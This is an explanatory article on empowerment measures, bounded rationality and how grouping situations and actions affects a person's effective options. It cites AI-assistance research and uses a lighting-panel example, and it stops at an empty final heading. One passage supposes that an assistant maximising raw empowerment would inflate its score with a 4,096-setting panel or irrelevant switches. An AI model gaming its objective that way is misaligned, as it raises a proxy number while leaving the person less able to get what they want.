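# How abstraction and chunking affect the options a person can use

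## What does it mean to estimate a person's options, and why does grouping matter?

A person's options are the outcomes they could choose to bring about, and estimating them means putting a number on how many there are. Researchers in artificial intelligence have worked on such estimates since the mid-2000s, at first to give simulated agents a general-purpose drive, and later to build assistants that are useful to people without knowing their aims. The usual estimates count every outcome within a person's reach. But people have limited attention, memory and time, so they can reliably bring about only some of those outcomes, which are their effective options. People enlarge this smaller set by grouping, which means treating many situations or many actions as one, or running a long sequence of actions as a single routine. *The Value of Abstraction*, by Ho, Abel and colleagues, reviews this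 kind of simplification as a way for any agent to get more out of finite computation, experience, time and memory.

A living room's lights might have 64 settings, each with its own wall button that always works. The owner may see these as 64 separate settings, or as eight familiar scenes (reading, dinner, film and so on), each with eight variants that differ slightly in warmth or brightness. The lamps and wiring are the same either way, but the owner's options may differ.

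### Counting options in bits

In the theory behind the estimates, the state is the condition of the world at a given moment, including the hour, who is at home, and which lights are on. An action is something the person does, such as pressing a button. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. For example, an owner's policy at seven o'clock might be to press a dinner setting on nine evenings out of ten and a film setting on the other.

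A bit is the amount of information that settles a choice between two equally likely possibilities. Six yes-or-no questions, each of which halves the field, will find one setting among 64, so news of which setting is on is worth six bits if all 64 were equally likely beforehand. Mutual information is the number of bits that knowing one variable tells you about another. For the action A and the resulting state S it is

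I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A),

where H(S) is the uncertainty about the lights before you learn which button the owner pressed, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If the owner presses buttons at random, the mutual information is 6 − 0 = 6 bits. If a fault turns on the same lamp whatever the owner presses, it is zero. And if the owner only ever uses two of the settings, equally often, it is one bit, even though the other 62 buttons work perfectly well.

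So mutual information depends on habits as well as on wiring. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), took the habits out. They treated the action as a message that the agent sends and the later reading of its sensors as the message that it receives, and asked how much could get through if the agent chose its actions in whatever way got the most through. Communication engineers call that maximum the channel capacity. Klyubin and colleagues called it empowerment:

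empowerment = the maximum of I(A; S) over all probability distributions on A.

When each action's outcome is certain, the maximum is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct outcomes. For the room, that is log₂ 64 = 6 bits. Their own example was an agent on an open grid that can step in four directions or stand still. In five steps it can reach 61 cells, which gives log₂ 61, or about 5.93 bits, so it is almost as empowered as the owner of the lights.

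Empowerment counts the outcomes an agent can produce, not its actions. An agent with a hundred actions that all lead to the same result has no control, so its empowerment is zero. In a companion paper, *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv gave the example of turning a page with the left hand or the right. They treated these as one "logical action" if only the visible page matters, unless other criteria, such as the costs of actions, also matter. Their measure doesn't include these costs. Most of what follows about grouping concerns this exception.

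Empowerment, by contrast, took limits on perception into account from the start, because it measures how much an agent's actions can affect what its own sensors detect. When Klyubin and colleagues put a pushable box on the grid, empowerment near the box rose as high as 7.79 bits for an agent that could see the box, and stayed at 5.93 for one that could not. By the same reasoning, an owner who cannot see any difference between the variants of a scene has eight distinguishable outcomes, or 3 bits. An owner who sees the differences but thinks in scenes still has 6 bits, three for the scene and three for the variant, because grouping in thought does not change empowerment.

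### Helping without knowing the goal

The more familiar way to build an assistant is to have it infer what the person wants and help them get it. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) showed in *AvE* how this can go wrong. In one of their simulations, four blocks trapped a simulated person at the centre of a grid, and only the assistant could move the blocks. The person always reached the goal, in 2.57 steps on average, when the assistant worked from a list of two candidate goals that included the true one. The success rate fell to 55% when the true goal was missing from the list, and it was 50% when the list held every cell on the grid. In the failed runs, the assistant had pushed a block onto the goal, and the person then stood beside it until time ran out, giving the assistant no further clue.

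An assistant that raised the person's empowerment succeeded in every trial, without relying on a list of goals that could be wrong. It took a slower route, averaging 4.8 steps, and Du and colleagues say that goal inference does better when the set of goals is small and correct. The argument for empowerment therefore applies when the assistant doesn't know the person's goals. For example, a household assistant that cannot tell whether the owner is about to read, sleep or receive guests can still keep all the lights working.

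Two early versions of the idea measured different things. On the grid, Du and colleagues took the logarithm of the number of distinct end states in 1,000 sampled trajectories. For a study in which 20 people tried to land a simulated spacecraft, they instead used the variance of the craft's final positions over ten random continuations. People landed successfully 33% of the time with that bonus in the assistant's training, against 17% without it. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers and colleagues, 2024) measures the mutual information between the person's present action and the state a random number of steps later. This measure, called "effective empowerment", is computed from how the person and the assistant actually behave, not from the best possible behaviour.

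Effective empowerment, despite its name, does not count effective options, and neither does the measure that Du and colleagues used. Random continuations show where a person might end up by pressing keys blindly rather than what the person could choose on purpose. A measure based on behaviour can err in the opposite direction. If an owner uses the same reading setting every evening, their actions don't vary, so the mutual information is zero, even though they could switch to dinner lighting at any moment. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, explain effective empowerment with two agents in locked rooms, one of whom has a key. They credit the key-holder with more of it, even if the key-holder chooses not to leave. Their intuition about options is right, but their formula, read strictly, would not count a key that its holder never uses.

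### What the six bits take for granted

Six bits is the right figure for the panel, but applying it to the owner assumes that the owner picks the right setting every time. The capacity covers only the path from button to lamps, not the path from wish to button. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment – an Introduction*, point out that even an empowerment-driven agent does not choose its actions according to the distribution that achieves the capacity. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, describe the maximising policy as a way to score a state, "not a model of what the human will do".

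Some arithmetic shows how large the gap can be with the same six-bit panel. Suppose the owner wants each of the 64 settings equally often. If the owner gets the right one nine times in ten, and the mistakes scatter evenly over the other 63, the mutual information between the setting wanted and the setting obtained is about 4.9 bits. If the owner is right half the time, it drops to about 2.0 bits. A second owner always gets the scene right but picks the variant at random. This owner gets the exact setting only one time in eight, but the mutual information is 3 bits because every mistake stays inside the right scene.

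However, two people can have the same number of bits even if one gets what they want far more often. Suppose an electrician crossed the wires so that each button turned on its neighbour's setting, and the owner never noticed. The lights would still reveal exactly which setting the owner had wanted, so the mutual information would be 6 bits, but the owner would never get that setting. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove the general point and give a case with two goals in which the mutual information is 0.9 bits whether the person succeeds 90% of the time or never. This is the reason to define effective options by what a person can reliably bring about, and to use information to measure how much a person must process to choose.

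An assistant rewarded for raw empowerment could replace the panel with one of 4,096 settings and double its score to 12 bits, even though the owner was already struggling with 64. In a starker example from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, a person has four possible goals and three moves. With one assistant, the person can flip any of seven switches that have no bearing on the goals, which gives 9 bits of empowerment but no chance of reaching any goal. With the other, the person can reach every goal, and empowerment is about 3.7 bits. An assistant that maximises empowerment would choose the useless switches. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, also object that empowerment does not account for bounded rationality, and they build a measure of power that can allow for human error.

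The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon used the term "bounded rationality" for reasonable choice by a creature with limited abilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes the perfectly rational agent of economic theory as having complete information about its options, perfect foresight of their consequences, and the means to work out which is best. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon found no evidence that people do such computations when a choice is at all complex. He distinguished the alternatives objectively open to a person from the subset the person "considers", and argued that limits on computation are as real a constraint as limits on how fast a body can move. In chess, for example, eight moves by each side in the middle game allow about 10²⁴ legal continuations. Simon tried looking first for clearly won positions, then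 examining only the lines that might lead to them. Starting from each of the two positions he tried, this left fewer than 100 lines to examine. The reduction depends on grouping many different arrangements of the pieces into one coarse category, "clearly won".

### Four kinds of grouping

The word "abstraction" covers several different things, and it is easy to take evidence about one of them for evidence about another.

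People group situations. The owner of the lights may treat a wet Tuesday and a clear Thursday alike as "an evening alone" and light the room the same way on both. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn by trial and error, call this state abstraction, which means mapping many states to a smaller number of abstract ones. Grouping reduces what the owner has to notice and remember. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2022) argue in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* that human planning relies on this sort of simplification.

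People also group actions, as in the eight scenes. The owner may have noticed every detail of the evening and still cut the first choice from 64 candidates to eight. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of methods for programs to learn at several levels of detail, distinguishes this from state abstraction. It lists techniques for handling a large set of actions at a single moment, including eliminating some of them and filtering them by what the situation allows.

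Chunking groups actions over time. A chunk is a sequence that a person stores and uses as a unit. On leaving the house, for example, the owner may switch off the lamps, lower the blind and set the hall light in one practised run, without deciding on each step. The counterpart in reinforcement learning is called an "option", but it is also called a "temporally extended action", which avoids confusion with options in the sense of outcomes. A person can have chunks without having the other kinds of grouping. *State Abstraction in MAXQ Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* noted that most work on layered learning programs had dealt only with extended actions. In experiments with one such program, it found that ignoring irrelevant parts of the state was also very important, and in most cases essential.

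Finally, an interface can do the grouping. A manufacturer might sell a panel with eight scene buttons, or an assistant might offer a menu or a macro, which is a single command that carries out a sequence of actions. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding assistant that does something similar. It writes the predictable stretch of a program and stops where the programmer has a real decision to make. Unlike grouping in the head, grouping by an interface can take options away. If each of the eight buttons leads to eight variants, the panel still gives 6 bits, but if the buttons are the only choices, it gives 3 bits and the owner loses 56 of the 64 settings. The interface's groups may also not match the user's, as when a panel is sorted by colour temperature but its owner thinks in terms of dinner and films.

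Evidence that people chunk a practised routine is not evidence that a new panel will help them. Likewise, an experiment in which a menu speeds people up does not necessarily show that they have grouped anything in their own minds. The first question is whether grouping lets a person reliably bring about more options with the same attention, memory and time. If it does, a separate question is whether an assistant can supply the grouping to someone who does not already have it.

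## Why would a limit on information lead someone to group situations together?

Noticing and thinking take effort, so a distinction is worth making only if it improves the choice enough to justify that effort. If processing information were effortless, the owner of the lights would notice everything about each evening and pick the best setting for it, with no need to treat two different evenings alike. Since about 2010, a series of models has described this tradeoff mathematically. Groups appear in their solutions once processing information takes enough effort, even though the models don't assume that people form groups.

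### The cost of departing from a habit

Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, begin with a default policy, p₀(a), which describes what a person would do without thinking about the present situation. Thinking moves the person to another policy, and the model assigns a cost to that change. Ortega and Braun assume that the cost of making an event certain depends only on how probable it was beforehand, that less probable events cost more, and that the costs of successive steps add up. Only a logarithm meets these conditions, so making an event of probability p certain costs −(1/β) log p, where β is a constant.

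With the 64-button panel, an owner who would otherwise press at random needs 6 bits to choose a particular button. An owner who presses that button half the time by default needs only one bit. Choosing a scene and then a variant takes as many bits as choosing the button directly, so sorting the settings into scenes reduces the information needed only if the owner ignores some distinctions between settings. Two-level models are an exception because they can weight the bits used in each step differently.

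A person who thinks a little may still be undecided between several actions. The average cost is then proportional to the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

D(p ‖ p₀) = Σₐ p(a) log [p(a) / p₀(a)].

It is zero when the person simply follows the default. Write w for the present situation and U(w,a) for the utility of action a in it. The person's best policy is the one that maximises

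Σₐ p(a|w) U(w,a) − (1/β) D(p(a|w) ‖ p₀(a)).

This is expected utility minus the cost of thinking. Physicists use the same expression, with the sign reversed, for free energy, the part of a system's energy that can do work, and the models have inherited the name. They have also inherited "inverse temperature" for β. Setting the derivative for each action to zero, while keeping the probabilities summing to one, gives the solution:

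p(a|w) = p₀(a) exp(βU(w,a)) / Z(w),

where Z(w) is the sum of p₀(a) exp(βU(w,a)) over all actions.

The model multiplies each action's default probability by a factor that grows with the action's utility. Suppose the owner by default picks the reading setting nine times in ten and the dinner setting otherwise, and that tonight dinner lighting is worth one unit more. The owner then picks the dinner setting 23% of the time with β = 1 and 69% of the time with β = 3. As β approaches zero, the factor approaches one for every action, and the person follows the default regardless of utility. As β grows without limit, the probability of picking the best action approaches one, unless that action has zero probability under the default, in which case it stays at zero for every β.

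Genewein, Leibfried and colleagues (2015), in *Bounded Rationality, Abstraction, and Hierarchical Decision-Making*, illustrate the formula with an agent reaching for a cup. Two of its four possible grasps work almost equally well, with utilities of 3 and 3.1. A third spills half the contents and has a utility of 1, and the fourth fails and has a utility of 0.02. If the agent starts from a default that gives each grasp the same probability, they find that it needs about one bit of processing to get 96% of the maximum utility and almost two bits to get 99.999%. The agent uses the first bit mostly to avoid the two bad grasps and the rest to distinguish between the two good ones. Since the utilities of the good grasps differ by only 0.1, an agent with limited capacity is better off treating them as the same.

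### The best habit to start from

The cup involves only one situation. Grouping situations requires a person who meets many of them with the same default. Genewein and Braun (2013), in *Abstraction in decision-makers with limited information processing capabilities*, ask which default works best on average if situation w occurs with probability p(w). The answer follows from splitting the average cost into two parts:

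Σ_w p(w) D(p(a|w) ‖ p₀(a)) = I(W;A) + D(p(a) ‖ p₀(a)).

Here p(a) is how often the person takes action a overall. The last term is never negative, and it disappears when p₀(a) = p(a). So the best default is the person's own average behaviour. What remains of the cost is the mutual information between situations and actions, and the problem becomes to maximise

E[U(W,A)] − (1/β) I(W;A).

The mutual information here is the policy complexity, which measures how much a person's actions depend on their situation. Empowerment instead concerns the link from actions to the states that follow.

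Claude Shannon's rate-distortion theory has the same mathematical form. It describes the least distortion possible when a channel cannot carry all of a message, as when someone compresses a photograph into a small file. In a rate-distortion model of choice, the message is the situation, the output is the action, and the distortion is lost utility. Economists call this approach rational inattention.

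Two equations describe the solution, and each depends on the other:

p(a|w) = p(a) exp(βU(w,a)) / Z(w)

p(a) = Σ_w p(w) p(a|w).

The first says how to respond to each situation, given the default. The second says that the default is the average of those responses. To solve them together, researchers use the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, named after Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto, who each published on the method in 1972. It starts from a guess p₁(a) that gives every action some probability, then repeats two steps:

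pₖ(a|w) = pₖ(a) exp(βU(w,a)) / Zₖ(w)

pₖ₊₁(a) = Σ_w p(w) pₖ(a|w).

For this problem the procedure always converges to the best solution.

Genewein and Braun tried it on two equally likely tasks. Each task had a specialised action worth 1 in that task and 0 in the other. A third action, the compromise, was worth 0.7 in both tasks, and a fourth was worth nothing in either. With β = 1 and equal starting probabilities, the compromise rises from 25% of the default to 30% after one round and 34% after two, because it gains in both tasks while each specialised action gains in only one. Eventually the actor always chooses the compromise, whichever task it faces. With β = 100, the actor always chooses the right specialised action. The switch between specialised actions and the compromise comes when 1/β is about 0.55.

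That figure is based on nats, because the exponential formula uses natural logarithms, so it needs converting before it can be compared with penalties per bit. A bit is about 0.693 nats, so the penalty per bit is 0.693/β, and the switch came at about 0.38 units of utility per bit.

### Sixteen evenings

Suppose the owner of the lights has 16 equally likely kinds of evening, four in each of four categories (reading, films, dinners and parties). Reading and films form a super-category of quiet evenings, and dinners and parties form a super-category of evenings with company. A setting made for one kind of evening is worth 3 on that evening and nothing on any other. A general setting for one category, such as dinners, is worth 2.2 on any evening in that category. A broad setting for one super-category, such as evenings with company, is worth 1.6 on any evening in that super-category.

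To match the setting to the exact evening, the owner must process log₂ 16 = 4 bits. Matching the category takes 2 bits and matching the super-category takes 1. Using one setting all the time takes none, and the best choice is then one of the broad settings, which is worth 1.6 on half of the evenings, or 0.8 on average. Subtracting the price of the bits gives these net values:

| Policy | Average utility | Bits | Net at 0.3 per bit | Net at 0.5 | Net at 0.7 | Net at 0.9 |
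|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact evening | 3.0 | 4 | **1.8** | 1.0 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| Category | 2.2 | 2 | 1.6 | **1.2** | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Super-category | 1.6 | 1 | 1.3 | 1.1 | **0.9** | 0.7 |
| One fixed setting | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | **0.8** |

The owner's best policy depends on how much utility each extra bit must add to be worth using. Going from one fixed setting to super-categories adds 0.8 units of utility for one bit, going from super-categories to categories adds 0.6 for one more bit, and going from categories to exact evenings adds 0.8 for two more, or 0.4 per bit. Among these four policies, the exact one is best when the required gain is below 0.4 per bit, categories are best between 0.4 and 0.6, super-categories between 0.6 and 0.8, and the fixed setting above 0.8.

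These policies never make mistakes at their own level of detail, but the full model allows mistakes. At a price of 0.5 per bit, its best solution uses only the four category settings and picks the right one about 88% of the time. The owner then earns 1.93 with 1.26 bits, for a net value of 1.30, compared with 1.2 for the error-free category policy. Allowing mistakes also keeps the categories worth using up to a price of about 0.72 per bit, instead of 0.6.

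This owner can choose from 22 settings (16 exact, four general and two broad) but uses only four of them at a price of 0.5. How many the owner uses depends on the stakes as well as the price. If every payoff doubled, a price of 0.5 would have the same effect as 0.25 did before, and matching the lights to the exact evening would be worthwhile. In this model, a person's everyday habits can therefore understate what they could do if the stakes were higher.

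### The recommender simulation

The payoffs in the example come from a simulation by Genewein and colleagues. Their system is told which of 13 items a customer has bought and recommends something else. The best specific recommendation, such as a sleeve for a laptop, is worth 3. The best seller in the right category, such as computers or fruit, is worth 2.2, and the best seller in the right super-category (electrical goods, or food and cooking) is worth 1.6.

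With β = 1.3, which deducts about 0.53 units of utility per bit, specific recommendations for most items did not add enough utility to justify the information they required. The system gave the same response to all purchases in a category, except for three items that still got specific recommendations. This agrees with the calculation for the 16 evenings, where 0.53 falls in the range in which grouping by category is best.

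Genewein and colleagues then raised β step by step. At the lowest values, the system gave the same response to every item. As β rose, it passed through several levels of abstraction until it had a specific response for each item. Average utility rose throughout, but the set of recommendations in use changed in jumps. Over a range of β, the system kept the same set and chose from it less randomly, until a small further rise in β brought in a finer set. Genewein and colleagues attribute the jumps to the sharp steps in the payoffs. Someone whose payoffs vary more smoothly might therefore refine their groups gradually, so a lack of jumps in a person's behaviour would not be strong evidence against the model.

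The same approach can group actions as well as situations. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) applies it to pairs of states and actions in reinforcement learning, where a larger β again gives finer groups. If the method groups only the states, it reduces to ordinary state abstraction.

### Why the groups follow utility

Two situations end up in the same group when the same action does well in both. The formula doesn't measure how alike the situations are. The simulated shop would treat a laptop and a game pad alike because the same best seller suits buyers of both, whatever the two objects look like. The best sellers in fruit and in baking are equally good recommendations for someone who has bought pancake mix, so judged by payoffs, pancake mix belongs with strawberries as much as with flour.

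Genewein and Braun found that situations can share a response even when the limit on information is loose. In one simulation, an actor coloured squares on a three-by-three grid. One task rewarded every coloured square but required an empty row and an empty column, so the best patterns had four coloured squares. Another task rewarded any pattern with exactly four coloured squares. Many patterns were perfect for the second task, but under a loose limit (β = 10) the actor used only those that were also perfect for the first. It earned just as much reward this way and no longer had to tell the two tasks apart.

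A simulated predator in the 2015 paper shows how this grouping differs from grouping by resemblance. It meets animals of nine sizes: small ones of 2, 3 or 4 units, medium ones of 6, 7 or 8, and large ones of 10, 11 or 12. It can hunt the small and medium animals but must flee from the large ones, and it has special hunting methods only for particular small animals. Genewein and colleagues gave it about two bits for perception, without specifying which sizes it should distinguish. It distinguished each small size, but grouped all the medium animals together and all the large ones together. It therefore treated 6 and 8 as the same but separated 8 from 10, though both pairs differ by two units. When Genewein and colleagues penalized information more heavily at the stage of choosing an action, the predator distinguished only between prey and predators.

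*Support sufficiency as action-sufficient compression* (2026) gives a general form of the idea. To compress information without making worse decisions, a system only needs to keep apart situations that call for different actions. It does not need enough information to reconstruct the situation. If some loss is acceptable, the system can also group together situations that call for different actions, as long as the expected loss in decision quality is small.

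According to *Rational Inattention and Perceptual Distance* (2019), economists have objected to models of attention that ignore resemblance, because similar things should be harder to tell apart and a model without this property can predict the wrong behaviour. For the owner of the lights, mutual information treats two nearly identical shades of white as no harder to tell apart than white and red, if the probabilities are the same. In *Rationally Inattentive Behavior* (2017), Caplin, Dean and Leahy trace this to an assumption they call "Invariance under Compression", under which splitting one situation into two with the same payoffs for every action does not change behaviour. They regard the model as an ideal form of choice under limited attention.

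The objection is strongest when the difference is hard to see, as with the two shades of white. It matters less when a person can easily see every difference and the effort goes into deciding what to do about it. A dinner for four and a dinner for six are easy to tell apart, and an owner who lights them the same way probably does so because the same light suits both. For such choices, utility is the better guide to how a person groups situations.

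### Finding the groups without solving the equations

The model describes the best compressed behaviour, but not how anyone would find it. Blahut-Arimoto is not a plausible account of a person's thinking, because every round uses 352 utilities, one for each pair of the 16 evenings and 22 settings. A person who could work through all of those would have no need to group anything. Ortega and Braun raise a more general version of this problem. If people had to work out the best use of their limited resources, they would face a harder problem than a perfectly rational person does, and they would also have to work out how much effort to spend on it.

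Ortega and Braun reply that the person must not reason about the limits at all. The person searches at random and stops when time or energy runs out, and the formula is how an observer would describe the result. *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2014) likewise describes an interrupted search as looking from outside as if it were optimising free energy. Ortega and Braun compare the search to drawing numbered balls from an urn and remembering the highest number so far. More draws give a better result, but each adds less than the one before. In their example, with numbers from 1 to 10 and a penalty of 0.02 per draw, the best time to stop was after about 35 draws. The number of draws corresponds to β. They prove that the search and the formula converge as the number of draws grows, but by then both pick the highest number nearly every time. The proof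 is therefore little help in understanding the middle range, where the interesting groups form.

A different kind of search reproduces the formula exactly. The person draws a candidate action from the default and accepts it with probability exp(β(U − T)), where T is an aspiration level at least as high as the best utility available. If they reject it, they draw another. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, tried a search of this kind on a million candidate policies. The length of the search depended on β and on the mix of good and bad candidates, but not on how many candidates there were.

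The average number of candidates a person must draw is at least 2 to the power of the number of bits. An owner who draws evenly from the 16 exact settings, and accepts only the right one, needs 16 tries on average. The average falls to four tries with the four category settings and two with the two broad ones. Each bit the owner saves by grouping halves the average number of tries.

However, the search works this well only if the person already has a good default, and Genewein and Braun acknowledge that their framework leaves out the effort of finding one. Grau-Moya and Braun (2015) address this most fully in *Adaptive information-theoretic bounded rational decision-making with parametric priors*. In their simulation, a decision-maker with ten actions met five environments in random order and accepted or rejected candidates as before. After each accepted action, it shifted its default slightly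 towards that action. As the default gradually approached the Blahut-Arimoto solution, the search needed fewer candidates. With a higher β, each choice took more candidates and the default converged more slowly. Grau-Moya and Braun suggest that people might also choose quickly while their habits change slowly. Genewein and colleagues also tried sampling on the recommender problem, but they describe their version as a naive proof of concept and say it is unclear how to choose some of its settings.

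Sampling therefore answers the objection that a person would have to solve the equations. But to accept or reject a dinner setting, the owner must know how good it would be tonight, so they must already know what kind of evening it is. They also need an aspiration level at least as high as the best available result. So the procedure saves effort in searching through actions but not in noticing the situation. Genewein and Braun offer another reading of the same formula, in which the limit is on noticing, because information about the situation reaches the person through a channel of limited capacity. That reading explains why a person would miss some distinctions, but not how they come to miss the least valuable ones.

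Genewein and colleagues accept that mutual information is only a lower bound on the processing that any real mechanism must do. They account for differences in efficiency through the weight on each bit of processing, which they say is often hard to determine in practice. In the example of the 16 evenings, someone who always matches the category must process at least 2 bits per evening, but the model does not predict how much more a particular person would process. Measuring how close people come to the bound requires experiments on people.

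## When does deciding in two steps save effort?

Choosing a scene and then a variant takes the same 6 bits as choosing one of 64 buttons, so any effort saved by deciding in two steps must come from something the bit count leaves out. Genewein and colleagues looked for such a saving by adding an intermediate variable, X, to the one-step model, in which a person goes straight from the situation W to the action A. In their serial model, X is a percept, and the person acts on it without looking at the situation again. In their parallel model, X is a group of actions, and the person looks at the situation again to choose within the group.

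### Acting on an impression

In the serial arrangement, the owner glances around the room, forms an impression such as "dinner for four", and presses a button on the strength of it. The situation, the percept and the action form a chain, W → X → A, and each link has its own price. The best policy maximises

E[U] − (1/β₁) I(W;X) − (1/β₂) I(X;A).

A chain can't pass on more information than its narrowest link carries, so both links must carry at least I(W;A) bits. An owner who always gets the exact setting therefore processes 6 bits when looking and another 6 when acting. This arrangement saves no bits, but it shows which distinctions are worth noticing.

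Genewein and colleagues compared the simulated predator whose optimised sensor lumped all large animals together with one whose sensor measured size with random error, as an ordinary instrument might. Both sensors carried about 2 bits. The predator with the ordinary sensor gained less utility because it used part of its 2 bits to tell large animals apart, when the right response to all of them was to flee. When the penalty for processing at the action stage was ten times as high, both predators gained about 3 units of utility, but the one with the optimised sensor used less information because it distinguished only between prey and predators.

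### Narrowing the choice first

The parallel arrangement is closer to picking a scene and then a variant. In what follows, the sorting step picks a group x, and the refining step picks an action within it. Each group has its own default, p(a|x). The default for "dinner" might give each of the eight dinner settings a probability of one-eighth and every other setting zero. The refining step starts from that narrowed default instead of from the owner's overall habits. The best policy maximises

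E[U] − (1/β₁) I(W;X) − (1/β₃) I(W;A|X),

where I(W;A|X) is the number of bits that the situation still provides about the action once you know the group. The solution has the same form as in the one-step model, but at two levels:

p(x|w) = p(x) exp(β₁F(w,x)) / Z(w)

p(a|w,x) = p(a|x) exp(β₃U(w,a)) / Z(w,x).

Here p(x) is how often the person uses group x, and p(a|x) is their average behaviour within it. F(w,x) is the utility the person can expect from the refining step when they use group x in situation w, minus the effort that step takes. A group is therefore good when the person can find a good action in it with little further thought.

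The bits divide between the steps according to an identity that holds for any three variables:

I(W,X;A) = I(X;A) + I(W;A|X).

If each evening calls for one of the 64 settings, and each setting is needed equally often, it takes 3 bits of information to choose the scene and 3 more to choose the setting within it.

A second identity shows that splitting a decision can even add bits. The two quantities that the objective charges for satisfy

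I(W;X) + I(W;A|X) = I(W;A) + I(W;X|A),

and the last term is never negative. So if both steps have the same price as a one-step decision, deciding in two steps never does better. It breaks even when the sorting step picks up nothing about the evening beyond what the final setting would reveal anyway. An owner who began by asking whether the evening was wet or clear, when the weather had no bearing on the lights, would use 7 bits instead of 6.

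### Where a saving can come from

Deciding in two steps may save effort if, for example, the sorting step takes less effort per bit. Suppose the owner normally uses 0.5 units of utility per bit, but has just laid the table and can recognise the scene using only 0.2 per bit. Choosing in one step uses 3.0 units. Choosing in two steps uses 0.6 for the scene and 1.5 for the variant, a total of 2.1.

Genewein and colleagues conclude that using both steps saves effort only if sorting takes less effort per bit than refining (β₁ > β₃) and X has too few values to carry all the information. If X had enough values for 64 groups of one setting each, sorting alone would do the whole job with 1.2 units of effort, leaving nothing to refine. If refining took less effort per bit, the owner should skip the sorting.

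Genewein and colleagues' medical simulation meets these conditions. A patient has a heart disease or one of two lung diseases, and each disease comes in two types. Choosing the best treatment for each of the six possibilities takes log₂ 6, or about 2.6, bits. A single processing unit can handle this, but each bit reduces utility by 0.1, or 0.26 in total. The researchers then supposed that engineers could make units that reduce utility by only about 0.067 per bit but handle at most 1.58 bits each. With just one of these units, some patients would get a less suitable treatment.

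Two of these units can handle the full 2.6 bits. An automated system sorts patients into three groups, which takes log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, and a specialist uses the remaining bit to identify the type. Patients do as well as before, and the processing effort falls to about 0.17. All of that saving comes from the lower effort per bit. Splitting the decision only makes it possible to use units that would be too small on their own. When Genewein and colleagues allowed six groups instead of three, the automated system provided all the information and the specialist added none.

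A limit on how many things a person can compare at once is therefore a second reason to split a decision. An owner who can compare only eight things at a time can use that capacity twice, first to compare eight scenes and then to compare eight variants. This reason doesn't apply to a limit on total time, because an owner with ten seconds for the whole choice has to divide them between the two steps.

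The third source is a stored default that the person reuses. The parallel objective includes no penalty for I(X;A), which measures how far knowing the group narrows the actions. Somebody has already worked out which settings suit a dinner, and the owner reuses the result without further effort. Counting tries shows how much effort this can save. An owner who draws buttons at random until the right one turns up needs 64 tries on average. Drawing scenes first takes eight tries on average, and drawing variants within the right scene takes another eight, for a total of 16. Splitting the search saves tries because each extra bit doubles a search's length.

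This works only if the owner can reject a scene without trying its variants, so the owner must already know roughly how well each scene would do tonight. Learning this takes effort too. If it took as much effort as 480 tries, the owner would need ten choices to make up for it, since each choice saves 48 tries.

Recalling a stored default may also take effort. Genewein and colleagues describe a more general model that includes this effort as an added term, (1/β₂) I(X;A). The term applies, for example, when a machine has to read a set of parameters from memory. If each bit took the same effort in every kind of processing, the owner would need 3 bits to identify the scene, 3 to recall what it stands for, and 3 to pick the variant, for a total of 9 bits instead of 6. An owner who has to look up what "scene 5" means might therefore be better off with 64 labelled buttons.

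The best groups for the sorting step also depend on how often each situation comes up. In another version of the medical simulation, the budget for measurements was too small to identify every disease type. When all the types were equally common, the best automated system separated the heart disease from each of the two lung diseases. Only the heart specialist made further measurements, because the general treatment for heart disease was the least effective. When heart disease was more common, the best system identified its two types immediately and put both lung diseases in one group for a specialist to separate. By the same reasoning, an owner who gives dinners most evenings might want two dinner scenes and one scene for everything else.

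### When the sorting step makes mistakes

In these examples, the sorting step is good enough for its job. Gottwald and Braun (2018), in *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints*, examined what happens when the sorting step is not good enough. They extended the model to any number of steps and gave each decision-maker its own limit on information. In one of their examples, a call centre receives 24 kinds of call, divided into three topics, each with two subcategories of four calls. The exact reply to a call is worth 1, a reply meant for another call in the same subcategory is worth 0.85, and a reply meant for the topic's other subcategory is worth 0.7. A reply on the wrong topic is worth 0. Answering every call perfectly takes log₂ 24, or about 4.6 bits, which is more than any one operator can process.

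Getting the topic right matters most. If the centre always identified the topic and then picked a reply on that topic at random, it would earn 0.79 per call on average, compared with 0.26 if it picked from all 24 replies at random.

Gottwald and Braun first gave one operator 1.6 bits, just enough to separate three topics, and nine others 0.1 bits each. A strict hierarchy then did well. The first operator passed each call to one of three colleagues according to its topic, and that colleague passed it to one of six specialists, who each had four replies to choose from. Gottwald and Braun then cut the first operator to 1 bit and gave one colleague 0.5. The first operator could no longer tell the three topics apart reliably, and the hierarchy did worse than an arrangement in which these two operators sorted each call independently and their combined answers determined which of eight specialists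 took it.

In a third test, the first operator had 0.4 bits and the three colleagues had 2.6 bits each. In the strict hierarchy, each colleague could pass calls only to their own two specialists, so even a skilled colleague could not correct the first operator's mistakes. When Gottwald and Braun let the colleagues pass calls to any of the six specialists, the best solution was to ignore the first operator. Choosing a scene for the lights is similar to the strict hierarchy. If the owner picks the wrong scene, the right setting is not among its variants, however carefully they compare them, and they have to go back.

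Gottwald and Braun also compared many arrangements across 12 patterns of payoff and 148 sets of limits. The best six all had a few coordinators and more specialists. However, a decision-maker working alone also did well when its limit was much higher than the others'. This fits the medical simulation, in which splitting the decision helped because no unit with a low limit could do the whole job.

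### Planning on a coarser map

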